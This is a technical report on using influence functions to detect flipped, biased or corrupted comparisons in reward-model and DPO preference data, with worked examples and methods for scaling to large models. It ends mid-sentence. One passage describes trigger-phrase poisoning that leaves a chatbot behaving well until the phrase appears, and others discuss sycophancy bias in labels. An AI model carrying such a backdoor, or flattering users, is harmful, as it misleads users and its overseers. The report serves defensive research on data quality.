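# Using influence functions to find corrupted and biased comparisons in reward-model training data

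## What goes wrong in preference data, and what does an influence score measure?

Influence functions are a statistical technique for estimating how much a single training example affected a trained model. In 2025 several research groups applied them to the human judgments used to train chatbots, in which a person marks the better of two answers. A reward model, usually a language model with one added output, learns from these pairs to score any answer, and developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well. Some of the marks are wrong. An influence function gives each pair a number that estimates whether the pair makes the reward model better or worse, so a person can inspect the most suspect pairs first.

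The wider procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot. Other stages use tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. RLHF handles qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone and style, and for these the developer relies almost entirely on people's preferences.

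### From a click to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered one widely used dataset. Paid crowdworkers wrote messages to a language model, saw two possible replies to each, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight in training, whether the preference was strong or moderate. They spot-checked the workers' writing but did not filter workers by the quality of their labels.

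Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The label usually comes from a human annotator or a carefully prompted language model, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

To turn comparisons into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score for an answer, which it reads off at the answer's last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The margin $m$ is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The model assigns the recorded choice the probability

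$$\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-),$$

and the training loss for the comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m).$$

With a margin of 0, the model scores both responses equally and the loss is 0.69. A margin of 2 lowers the loss to 0.13. If someone reverses the label on that pair, the margin becomes −2, the loss rises to 2.13, and further training raises the score of the worse response relative to the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls this procedure logistic regression on reward differences. The loss depends only on these differences, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, and a single score has no absolute meaning.

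In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to raise the scores. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives PPO's objective as the reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's answers become more probable than they were under the starting model. Without the penalty, language models often drift into nonsense that scores well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons and leaves the reward implicit. With either method, the language model learns whatever patterns the labels contain, good or bad.

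### Four kinds of fault

The simplest fault in preference data is a slip, where a labeler means to click one answer and clicks the other. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, blame limited time, attention and care, and add that payment per example encourages careless work. Labelers are also poor at catching wrong labels afterwards. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online participants to choose between two AI answers and then justify the choice on a second page. In 200 trials, the second page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected, and participants failed to notice in 91% of them. Software can also produce wrong labels. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, where correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

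Biased labelers make errors that consistently favor the same kind of answer. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies two such biases, a preference for longer answers whatever their content and a preference for answers that flatter or agree with the user (sycophancy). The crowdworkers of Bai and colleagues often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Random errors in opposite directions partly cancel over thousands of comparisons, but biased errors do not, and the reward model can lower its training loss by learning the bias as it would any other pattern.

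Some corruption is deliberate. A malicious labeler could prefer the harmful answer whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and the chatbot might then behave well until someone types that phrase. In 2023, Casper and colleagues thought it was unclear how feasible such attacks on RLHF were. Researchers also reverse labels themselves, so that they can test a detector on data where they know which labels are wrong. Min and colleagues reversed 6.56% of the labels in one training set to favor longer answers, and 4.17% in another to favor sycophantic ones.

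Finally, labelers can disagree without anyone being wrong. When comparing two answers to a question about an integral, one labeler may choose the answer that shows every step and another the one that gives only the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats preference labels as judgments made under particular instructions and in a particular culture, not as ground truth. The Bradley-Terry loss fits one score per answer, so differences between people count as noise and the majority's taste prevails. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates between 63% and 77% from three well-known projects, some among labelers and some between labelers and researchers, but these rates don't show how much disagreement comes from carelessness and how much from taste.

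All of these look alike in the data file, where each is a prompt, two answers and a mark showing which answer was chosen. The usual check on a finished reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the chosen answer higher, and this does not reveal much either. Wu trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on Anthropic's data after swapping a random share of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average margin between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved once about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

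The damage also depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, the models kept most of their signal, but reversing the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. Labelers are also most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. Even an accurate count of errors is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which is a reason to estimate the effect of each comparison separately.

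### The influence function

The direct way to find out what a comparison contributes is to train the reward model with it and again without it. For a set of 15,000 comparisons that means 15,001 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, replace the removal with something smaller. Suppose one example $z$ counted very slightly more in the training loss, by an amount $\epsilon$. The best parameters would shift a little, and calculus gives the rate of that shift from the one model already trained:

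$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the trained parameters, and $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the example's loss, which points in the direction in parameter space where that loss rises fastest. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The same gradient shifts the parameters less in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because moving them there would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

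Parameters are rarely of interest in themselves, so a second step converts the shift into a change in some chosen quantity. For reward models that quantity is normally the loss on a trusted set, a small collection of comparisons whose labels the developer believes (the papers call it the validation set). The influence score of $z$ is then

$$I(z) = -\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

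Removing an example $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in trusted-set loss is $-I(z)/n$.

To illustrate the formula with one parameter, suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the model is the single value $\theta$ that minimises the average of $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. That value is the mean, 4. The second derivative is 1, so $H = 1$ and the influence of a number $z$ on the mean is $z - 4$. For the 10 this is 6, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower the mean by $6/5 = 1.2$. The mean actually falls by 1.5, to 2.5. The estimate is rough because one number in five is a large part of the data. With one example in 15,000, this source of error almost vanishes.

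Suppose a trusted measurement puts the true value at 3. The 10 scores +6, because giving it more weight would move the mean further from 3. The 3, which is exactly right, scores −1. The 1 is wrong by 2, but it scores −3, the most helpful of the five, because the mean is too high and the 1 pulls it down the most. An influence score measures a data point's effect on a particular model, as judged by a particular trusted set. It is evidence about whether a label is correct, and sometimes good evidence, but a faulty label can score as helpful. An honest preference for a long answer can also score as harmful if the trusted comparisons all come from readers who like short ones.

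The idea of influence is much older than language models. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treated influence as the first derivative of an estimator and used it to study how estimates hold up when the data depart slightly from a model's assumptions. For example, a number's influence on the mean grows without limit as the number moves away from the rest of the data, but its influence on a trimmed mean, which discards the extremes, is bounded. Through the 1970s and 1980s, Dennis Cook and others made influence a standard diagnostic for regression. They worked on small problems, such as a 1980 study with 24 data points and 10 parameters.

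Koh and Liang applied the method to machine learning. Its formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, but neural networks satisfy neither assumption. Koh and Liang tested the method on a small image-recognition network that had not finished converging, adding a constant to the Hessian to keep it invertible. They compared the predicted changes in loss with the actual changes after removing examples and training further, and found a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. This is encouraging, but their network had only 2,616 parameters, while a single gradient in Min and colleagues' work has 42 million entries.

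The same paper contains an early version of the task in this report. Koh and Liang reversed 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, trained a simple spam filter on them, and simulated a person who checks emails one by one and corrects the bad labels. Checking in order of influence repaired the data faster than checking in order of training loss or at random. They had no trusted set, so they used each email's influence on its own loss, which measures how much the model's fit to that email depends on having it in the training data.

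Sign conventions for influence scores differ between papers, which causes a lot of confusion. In the formula above, a positive score means the comparison is harmful, because giving it more weight would raise the trusted-set loss. Min and colleagues use this convention, but call comparisons with positive scores "negatively-contributing", which is easy to misread. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) uses the same sign and deletes the most positive examples first. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the minus, so a high score marks a comparison as beneficial, and the sign must be flipped before comparing its scores with the others. It also replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which in effect ignores curvature, and works with DPO instead of a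 separate reward model.

### AUC, precision and base rate

A researcher can turn influence scores into a detector by picking a threshold and flagging every comparison that scores above it. Suppose a dataset has six comparisons, four clean and two that the researcher deliberately flipped. The flipped ones score 5 and 2, and the clean ones score 4, 1, −1 and −3.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly picked flipped comparison scores higher than a randomly picked clean one, and calculating it requires no threshold. The two flipped and four clean comparisons form eight pairs. The flipped score of 5 is higher than all four clean scores, and the flipped score of 2 is higher than three of them, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

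Precision is the share of flagged comparisons that really are flipped. A threshold that flags every score of 2 or more catches both flipped comparisons and one clean one, for a precision of two thirds. But a third of this little dataset was corrupt to begin with. That proportion is the base rate, and precision depends on it heavily. If there are ten times as many clean comparisons, with the same spread of scores, the result is this:

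| | 4 clean comparisons | 40 clean comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped comparisons | 2 | 2 |
| Base rate | 33% | 4.8% |
| AUC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Flagged at a score of 2 or more | 3 | 12 |
| Precision | 67% | 17% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, with the same AUC, but its precision in the right-hand column is a quarter of that in the left because ten clean comparisons now score 4. The right-hand column is more realistic for planted corruption, since Min and colleagues planted flips at about that rate. A precision of 17% is still three and a half times that of random flagging, which saves time for someone who reads every flagged comparison before changing anything. Someone who automatically deletes or reverses all twelve will damage five correct labels for each bad one.

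## How is the influence of a single comparison calculated?

An influence score combines the gradient of the trusted-set loss, the inverse Hessian and the gradient of one training comparison. In a reward model built on a language model, each gradient has millions of entries. For a linear reward model with two features, the calculation fits on half a page and still shows why the method finds flipped labels and sometimes flags correct ones.

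A linear reward model represents each answer as a short list of numbers, called features, and gives every feature a weight. An answer's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Let $w$ be the list of weights and $d$ the feature difference, the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. The margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, is then $m = w^\top d$.

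Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, uses a model this simple. It ranks the language models with a Bradley-Terry fit, which Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat as a logistic regression in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. Each language model is one feature, $d$ is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, and the weights are the ratings on the leaderboard.

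### The gradient, the Hessian and the score

Koh and Liang derive the general influence formula in an appendix. Training minimizes the average loss, so the gradient of that loss is zero at the trained parameters. Giving example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum by a small amount $\Delta$. At the new minimum, the gradient of the average loss is about $H\Delta$, and it must cancel the gradient from the extra weight, $\epsilon\nabla L(z)$. So $H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla L(z) = 0$, which gives $\Delta = -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$.

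For a comparison, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Write $p = \sigma(m)$ for the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. As the margin grows, the loss changes at the rate $-(1-p)$, and its second derivative is $p(1-p)$. The margin changes with the weights at the rate $d$. The chain rule then gives the gradient of one comparison and the Hessian of the whole training set:

$$\nabla\ell = -(1-p)\,d, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top} + \lambda I.$$

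The last term, called damping, adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Without damping, $H$ has no inverse if none of the training pairs differ in some direction, because moving the weights in that direction doesn't change the loss. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias set $\lambda$ to 0.01.

Suppose the trusted set is a single comparison with feature difference $d_t$ and probability $p_t$. Putting both gradients into the influence formula gives

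$$I = -(1-p_t)\,(1-p)\;d_t^{\top} H^{-1} d.$$

When there are several trusted comparisons, Min and colleagues add up the right-hand side over all of them, while Fein and Aranguiz-Dias average it. This choice changes the scale of the scores but not their order.

The factor $1-p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded label, so it is large when the label conflicts with the rest of what the model has learned. The factor $1-p_t$ is the same probability for the trusted comparison, so the trusted pairs that the model predicts worst affect the score most. Neither factor can be negative, so the sign of the score depends only on $d_t^{\top}H^{-1}d$, which measures whether the training pair and the trusted pair push the weights the same way. If they do, the score is negative and the training pair is helpful.

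Koh and Liang derived the equivalent expression for ordinary logistic regression and checked whether each part is necessary. They trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and recalculated the influence of the training images on one test image with parts of the formula missing. Leaving out the factor for surprise exaggerated the influence of many images that the model already classified confidently. Leaving out the inverse Hessian made every training image with the test image's label look helpful, though many were harmful.

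### A worked example

Suppose a reward model has two features, quality and length, with weights of 1 and 0.5, so the longer of two equally good responses gets a higher reward. For simplicity, let the inverse Hessian be 5 times the identity matrix, so that both weights are equally easy to change.

The trusted pair is $d_t = (1, -1)$, in which the chosen answer is better by one unit and shorter by one unit. Its margin is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so $p_t = 0.62$ and $1 - p_t = 0.38$. Consider three training pairs:

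- In a sound pair, $(1, 0)$, the better answer won and the lengths were equal. The margin is 1 and $1-p$ is 0.27. The product $d_t^\top d$ is 1, so the score is $-0.38 \times 0.27 \times 5 \times 1 = -0.51$.
- In a flipped pair, $(-1, 1)$, the label points to an answer that is worse and longer. The margin is −0.5, $1-p$ is 0.62 and the product is −2, for a score of +2.35.
- In a correctly labelled pair, $(1, 2)$, the better answer also happens to be much longer. The margin is 2, $1-p$ is only 0.12 and the product is −1. The score is +0.23.

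The flipped pair stands out because it pushes the weights on both features in the opposite direction from the trusted pair, and because the model assigns its label a low probability. Removing it from a training set of 15,000 pairs would raise the weight on quality by about 0.0002 and lower the weight on length by the same amount.

The score of +0.23 is a false alarm. The label is correct, but the pair raises the weight on length more than it raises the weight on quality, and the trusted pair favours a short answer. In this example the false alarm is a tenth the size of the true one, so a threshold of 1 would separate them, whereas flagging every positive score would include both.

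Now keep the model and the three training pairs, and change the trusted pair to $(0.5, 1)$. This label is also correct, since the chosen answer is better by half a unit, but it is longer too. All the scores change:

| Training pair | $d$ (quality, length) | $1-p$ | Score with trusted pair (1, −1) | Score with trusted pair (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | (1, 0) | 0.27 | −0.51 | −0.18 |
| Flipped toward length | (−1, 1) | 0.62 | +2.35 | −0.42 |
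| Correct, and longer | (1, 2) | 0.12 | +0.23 | −0.40 |

The flipped pair is now the most helpful of the three. It still pushes the quality weight the wrong way, but it also pushes the length weight up, which lowers the loss on this trusted pair. So a trusted set with no labelling errors can still hide the fault a developer is looking for if its good answers tend to be long. Min and colleagues therefore built a separate trusted set of helpful, concise answers to look for length bias. Zhang and colleagues point out that the ordinary score treats the trusted set as an oracle, and they doubt that anyone can collect a fully reliable one for something as open-ended as human preference.

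The Hessian can also change which comparisons are flagged. In the example, both weights were equally easy to move. Suppose instead that the training answers differ far more in length than in quality, so that the curvature is 0.2 for quality and 0.8 for length. The inverse Hessian then has entries of 5 for quality and 1.25 for length. With the original trusted pair, the correct but longer pair now scores −0.11 instead of +0.23, so it is no longer wrongly flagged. The other comparisons constrain the length weight so strongly that one more long answer barely shifts it, and the pair's effect on the quality weight outweighs its effect on the length weight. The flipped pair's score falls to +1.47 but stays well above the others.

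Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix discards this correction. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suspect that losing it matters most for harmful comparisons. They argue that gradients alone can show that a training pair disagrees with a trusted one, but not whether the disagreement is surprising or just noise. This is their speculative explanation for their pruning results, and they did not test it by measuring the curvature around harmful pairs.

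### Wrong labels that the model has memorised

A neural network learns its features, but the formula for the gradient is almost the same. The loss still depends on the parameters only through the margin, so the gradient of the margin, $\nabla m$, replaces $d$. The factor $1-p$ is unchanged, which is a problem when the model has memorized a wrong label, because $1-p$ is then close to zero and shrinks the gradient of the comparison we want to find.

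With only two weights, the model in the example cannot fit the flipped pair without spoiling its fit to many others. A network with millions of parameters can use details that occur in this pair and nowhere else, such as an unusual name in the chosen answer. The margin on the flipped pair then rises as training continues, although the label is as wrong as before. If the pair's push on quality and length and everything else in the formula stay fixed, its score falls like this:

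| Margin on the flipped pair | $1-p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.62 | +2.35 |
| 0 | 0.50 | +1.89 |
| 2 | 0.12 | +0.45 |
| 4 | 0.02 | +0.07 |

At a margin of 4, the flipped pair scores lower than the correctly labelled pair that caused the false alarm, so a developer who reads the list from the top will reach the correct label first.

In a real network, the other terms change too. The Hessian contains $p(1-p)$, which also shrinks as the model becomes confident, and a smaller Hessian has a larger inverse. If the model memorised every comparison equally well, this would offset part of the fading. Damping limits the offset because it sets a minimum curvature. A model that fits clean pairs more easily than flipped ones will still leave the flipped ones with a larger $1-p$. Fading therefore depends on how long training lasts and how much spare capacity the model has. Min and colleagues passed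 over their data four times, which gives a model with 42 million trainable parameters some opportunity to memorise.

### Removing a comparison and reversing its label

The score describes what happens when a comparison gets slightly more or less weight. A developer who finds a wrong label can also keep the pair and swap the chosen and rejected answers. Koh and Liang estimate the effect of such a change by moving weight from the old version of an example to the new one. The estimate is the difference between the two versions' influences. They note that it applies to discrete changes such as a new label, because only the weight has to change gradually.

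For comparisons the difference is very simple. The old gradient is $-(1-p)d$. Reversing the label turns $d$ into $-d$ and $p$ into $1-p$, so the new gradient is $p\,d$. The new minus the old is just $d$. The predicted changes in the weights are therefore

$$\Delta w_{\text{remove}} = -\frac{1-p}{n}\,H^{-1}d, \qquad \Delta w_{\text{reverse}} = -\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}d.$$

Both changes cause shifts in the same direction, but the shift from reversing the label does not depend on $p$ and is larger by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. This factor is 1.6 for the flipped pair in the example and about 56 for the same pair once its margin reaches 4. For any reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, dividing a comparison's ordinary score by $1-p$ gives its score for relabelling. The next table shows the predicted change in trusted-set loss, multiplied by $n$, when the trusted pair is $(1, -1)$.

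| Training pair | Remove it | Reverse its label |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, (1, 0) | +0.51 | +1.89 |
| Flipped, (−1, 1) | −2.35 | −3.78 |
| Correct, and longer, (1, 2) | −0.23 | −1.89 |
| Flipped, memorised to a margin of 4 | −0.07 | −3.78 |

Ranking by the relabelling score brings the memorised flip back to the top, but it also makes the false alarm much worse. The correct but longer pair now looks half as harmful as the flipped pair, up from a tenth under the removal score. The relabelling score lacks the factor $1-p$, which reflected the model's strong agreement with that pair's label. Reversing a correct comparison also does more damage than deleting it, because it adds a bad label as well as losing a good one.

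The estimate of −3.78 for the memorised pair is probably too optimistic. A network that fitted the wrong label through an unusual name could fit the right label through the same name, and the weights that also affect other comparisons might hardly move. The first-order estimate assumes that the curvature stays constant while the label changes, which is hard to believe for a memorised pair.

Other work on influence also distinguishes between removing an example and relabelling it. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) gives a separate formula for how changing a training label affects test loss. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) simulates a label edit by removing the old example and adding the relabelled one. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip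 a Prediction*, subtract the old loss and add the new one for each relabelled example in a binary classifier. Their printed formula for the parameter change lacks a minus sign, which matters to anyone copying it into code. On a set of movie reviews, relabelling the examples that their score ranked highest moved the model's predictions more than changing those picked by several other scores, including the ordinary influence function.

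This shortcut works because a comparison has only two possible labels, and the gradient for one is a known multiple of the gradient for the other. There is no such shortcut for free text. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate one written response per instruction. The gradient of a rewritten response can't be derived from the gradient of the original, so the paper uses influence scores only to choose which examples to rewrite, not to predict the effect of rewriting them.

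### The score under direct preference optimisation

DPO uses the same loss with an implicit margin. Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the language model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the same model before DPO began. The margin is

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)},$$

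where $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how strongly training holds the model near the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, training must raise the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one by 10 to produce a margin of 1.

The reference model does not change, so it affects $p$ but drops out of the gradient. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Their difference, multiplied by $\beta$, takes the place of the feature difference $d$. With the identity matrix in place of the Hessian, and the sign turned round so that positive again means harmful, Zhang and colleagues' score for one trusted comparison is

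$$I_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta^2(1-p_t)(1-p)\,(g_t^+ - g_t^-)^{\top}(g^+ - g^-).$$

This score has the same parts as the score for a linear reward model. It uses the difference between the two answers' gradients, $g^+ - g^-$, so whatever the gradients have in common cancels. A comparison between two answers with nearly equal gradients so gets a score near zero, however far its prompt is from anything in the trusted set.

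If DPO training starts from the reference model, every margin is initially zero and every $1-p$ is one half. Scores computed at that point depend only on the gradients and cannot reflect how surprising a label is. As training proceeds, $1-p$ begins to differ between comparisons, so each score is specific to the checkpoint used to compute it. Zhang and colleagues recalculated their scores after each of five passes over the data.

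Gradient size could also distort the ranking. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer will often have a larger gradient than a short one. Without the Hessian, the formula compensates for this only through the match with the trusted set. This is a reason for caution when the suspected fault is a preference for length.

### What the formula assumes

The formula requires a strictly convex loss, a model trained to its minimum, and changes small enough for a linear estimate. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) stresses the convexity condition, which also requires the Hessian to be positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction. The linear reward model with damping satisfies this because no comparison can contribute negative curvature. In a neural network, the margin is a curved function of the parameters, so each comparison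 adds another term, $-(1-p)\nabla^2 m$, to the Hessian. This term can contribute negative curvature, and its weight, $1-p$, is largest for the labels that the model fits worst, which are often the suspect ones.

Koh and Liang's image network needed damping of 0.01 for this reason. Another 500,000 training iterations reduced its loss from 0.14 to 0.12, so it had not reached a minimum. Their analysis suggests that stopping near a minimum does limited harm to a ranking, because the estimated parameter change is then roughly one step of Newton's method plus a constant that is the same for every example. This argument does not apply if training stops far from any minimum.

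The assumption that changes are small can fail even in the linear case. Removing one comparison in 15,000 is a tiny change, but developers remove comparisons in batches. Min and colleagues' length experiment had about 984 flipped labels. Suppose all of them were copies of the flipped pair $(-1, 1)$. Adding up their separate influences predicts that removing them will raise the quality weight by 0.20 and lower the length weight by the same amount. But these pairs also supply about 15% of the curvature in that direction. Removing them lowers the curvature, which makes the recalculated step larger, at 0.24 for each weight. Real flips differ from one another, so the actual error could be smaller or larger.

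Yang and colleagues' results give an idea of how much such errors matter in a convex model. They used regularised logistic regression, which meets the formula's conditions, and looked for small sets of training examples that should reverse a particular prediction if relabelled. The set was often less than 2% of the data. When they relabelled it and retrained the model, the prediction reversed in 87% of cases on a hate-speech dataset, but in only about half on a dataset of graded essays.

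When retraining takes little compute, an analyst can check an influence estimate by removing the comparisons and retraining. Huang and colleagues use a first-order estimate to find the votes that most affect a leaderboard, then drop those votes and refit the ratings exactly. They confirmed that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the top-ranked model on Chatbot Arena. The refit rules out false positives, though the estimate may still miss influential sets of votes. Checking about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer, but for a large reward model, each check requires another training run.

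Luo and colleagues ran that kind of check on four language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, aiming to change how often the models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on this behaviour, deleted 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking or doubled its weight, and retrained with the examples in the same order. The effects were unstable and sometimes ran opposite to the prediction, and varying the weights did not produce a steady response. The models were trained to imitate written responses, so the result doesn't transfer directly to reward models. It is still a serious warning, since influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of deletion and reweighting.

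Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, avoid the inverse Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of a trained reward model, favouring versions with low training loss. For each training pair, they measure how its loss varies with the loss on a benchmark across these versions. If versions that fit the pair better also tend to do worse on the benchmark, giving the pair more weight should raise the benchmark loss. The score is minus the covariance of the two losses, after subtracting the average training loss from the pair's own loss, and a positive value again means the pair is harmful. When the loss around the trained model is a simple bowl and the samples stay close to the bottom, this covariance reduces to the influence formula, up to a constant. When the surface is flat in some directions or irregular, the samples can follow its actual shape, which a single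 Hessian cannot describe. The score is still a rate of change at the current data, so it also becomes less reliable when many pairs are deleted at once.

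## How are the scores computed for large reward models, and at what cost?

The main obstacle is the size of the Hessian. It has four entries for a reward model with two features, but would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ for a language model with eight billion parameters. Storing them at four bytes each would take about 256 million terabytes. Inverting the matrix would be harder still, because the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Practical methods therefore never build it. Some compute the same result indirectly, while others use a rougher approximation of the curvature or ignore it.

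### Fewer parameters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the language model's original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix holds 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with rank 16 trains a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, which together hold 131,072 numbers, and adds their product to the original matrix.

Min and colleagues trained Meta's open language model Llama-3-8B this way, with 41,947,136 trainable parameters. That count matches rank 16 on all seven weight matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, plus 4,096 weights for the reward output. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used rank 8 on the attention matrices of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, which gave them about 1.2 million trainable parameters.

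If a developer trains the reward model with LoRA, restricting the gradients to the LoRA weights loses nothing. Training doesn't change the original weights, so a comparison can affect the model only through the LoRA weights. For a model trained by updating all its weights, the developer would have to train a LoRA version as well, and its scores might not apply to the fully trained model.

In LoRA, doubling one of the two thin matrices and halving the other leaves their product unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. The Hessian is flat in such directions and therefore needs damping. It is also still far too large to store comfortably, at 5.8 terabytes for 1.2 million parameters and about 7,000 terabytes for 42 million.

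### Conjugate gradients

The influence formula doesn't need the inverse Hessian itself, only its product with the gradient of the trusted loss. Call that gradient $g$ and the product $x$. Finding $x$ means solving

$$(H + \lambda I)\,x = g.$$

A computer can solve this by multiplying $H$ by vectors, without constructing $H$ itself. For each vector, it computes the gradient of the training loss, takes the dot product of that gradient with the vector, and differentiates the result. Each multiplication takes a few times as much compute as an ordinary gradient.

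The method of conjugate gradients uses such products to improve a guess at $x$:

1. Start with $x = 0$. The residual $r$ is the part of $g$ that the guess does not yet explain, so at the start it equals $g$. Use it as the first search direction $p$.
2. Compute $h = (H + \lambda I)p$.
3. Move $x$ along $p$ by the step size $\alpha = r^\top r / p^\top h$, and subtract $\alpha h$ from the residual.
4. Take as the next direction the new residual plus $\beta$ times the old direction, where $\beta$ is the new squared length of the residual divided by the old one. This keeps later steps from undoing earlier ones.
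5. Repeat from step 2 until the residual is small or the budget of steps runs out.

Take the two-feature model again, with a curvature of 0.2 for quality and 0.8 for length, and let $g = (1, -1)$. Two rounds are enough:

| Round | Direction $p$ | $h$ | Step size $\alpha$ | $x$ afterwards | Residual afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.8) | 2 | (2, −2) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.96, 0.24) | (0.192, 0.192) | 3.125 | (5, −1.25) | (0, 0) |

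The result matches the one from the inverse Hessian, whose entries are 5 and 1.25. The score of a training comparison is then minus the dot product of $x$ with that comparison's gradient. In exact arithmetic the method needs at most one round per parameter, which would be 1.2 million rounds, but a good approximation often takes far fewer.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias depart from the textbook method to save memory, estimating each Hessian product from a fresh sample of 20 training comparisons. The main part of the curvature comes from the terms $p_i(1-p_i)$, one for each comparison, so a sample of 20 can measure it in at most 20 of 1.2 million directions. The estimated Hessian also changes each round, but the reasoning behind step 4 assumes it stays fixed. Their damping of 0.01 is meant to guarantee that the loss curves upward in every direction, but it does so only if no direction curves downward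 by more than 0.01. The quality of their solutions is therefore hard to judge from the theory.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's procedure uses more computation than it needs to. It solves a separate system for each of 100 trusted comparisons and, as written, recomputes the gradient of every training comparison each time. With roughly 8,500 training comparisons, that is about 850,000 gradients. Storing the gradients instead would take around 41 gigabytes. Since the final ranking uses only the average over the trusted comparisons, solving a single system with the average trusted gradient would give the same answer, provided the solver converges. To fit their budget, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias discarded the posts being summarised and dropped every comparison in which both summaries were longer than 24 tokens.

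### An average of inverses

*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses three approximations to replace the iterations with a formula that needs only dot products between gradients.

The first step is to replace the Hessian with the average of $v_i v_i^\top$, where $v_i$ is the gradient of training comparison $i$. This is valid on average if the labels are random draws from the model's own probabilities, but flipped labels are not. In the linear reward model, a comparison whose label has probability $p$ under the model contributes $p(1-p)\,dd^\top$ to the true curvature, while the replacement gives it $(1-p)^2\,dd^\top$. The replacement is nine times too large when $p = 0.1$ and one ninth of the true value when $p = 0.9$. It therefore makes the weights look hardest to move in the directions of badly fitted comparisons, which are often the suspect ones.

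They then treat each layer of the network separately, ignoring any curvature that links one layer to another. Finally, they swap the order of averaging and inverting:

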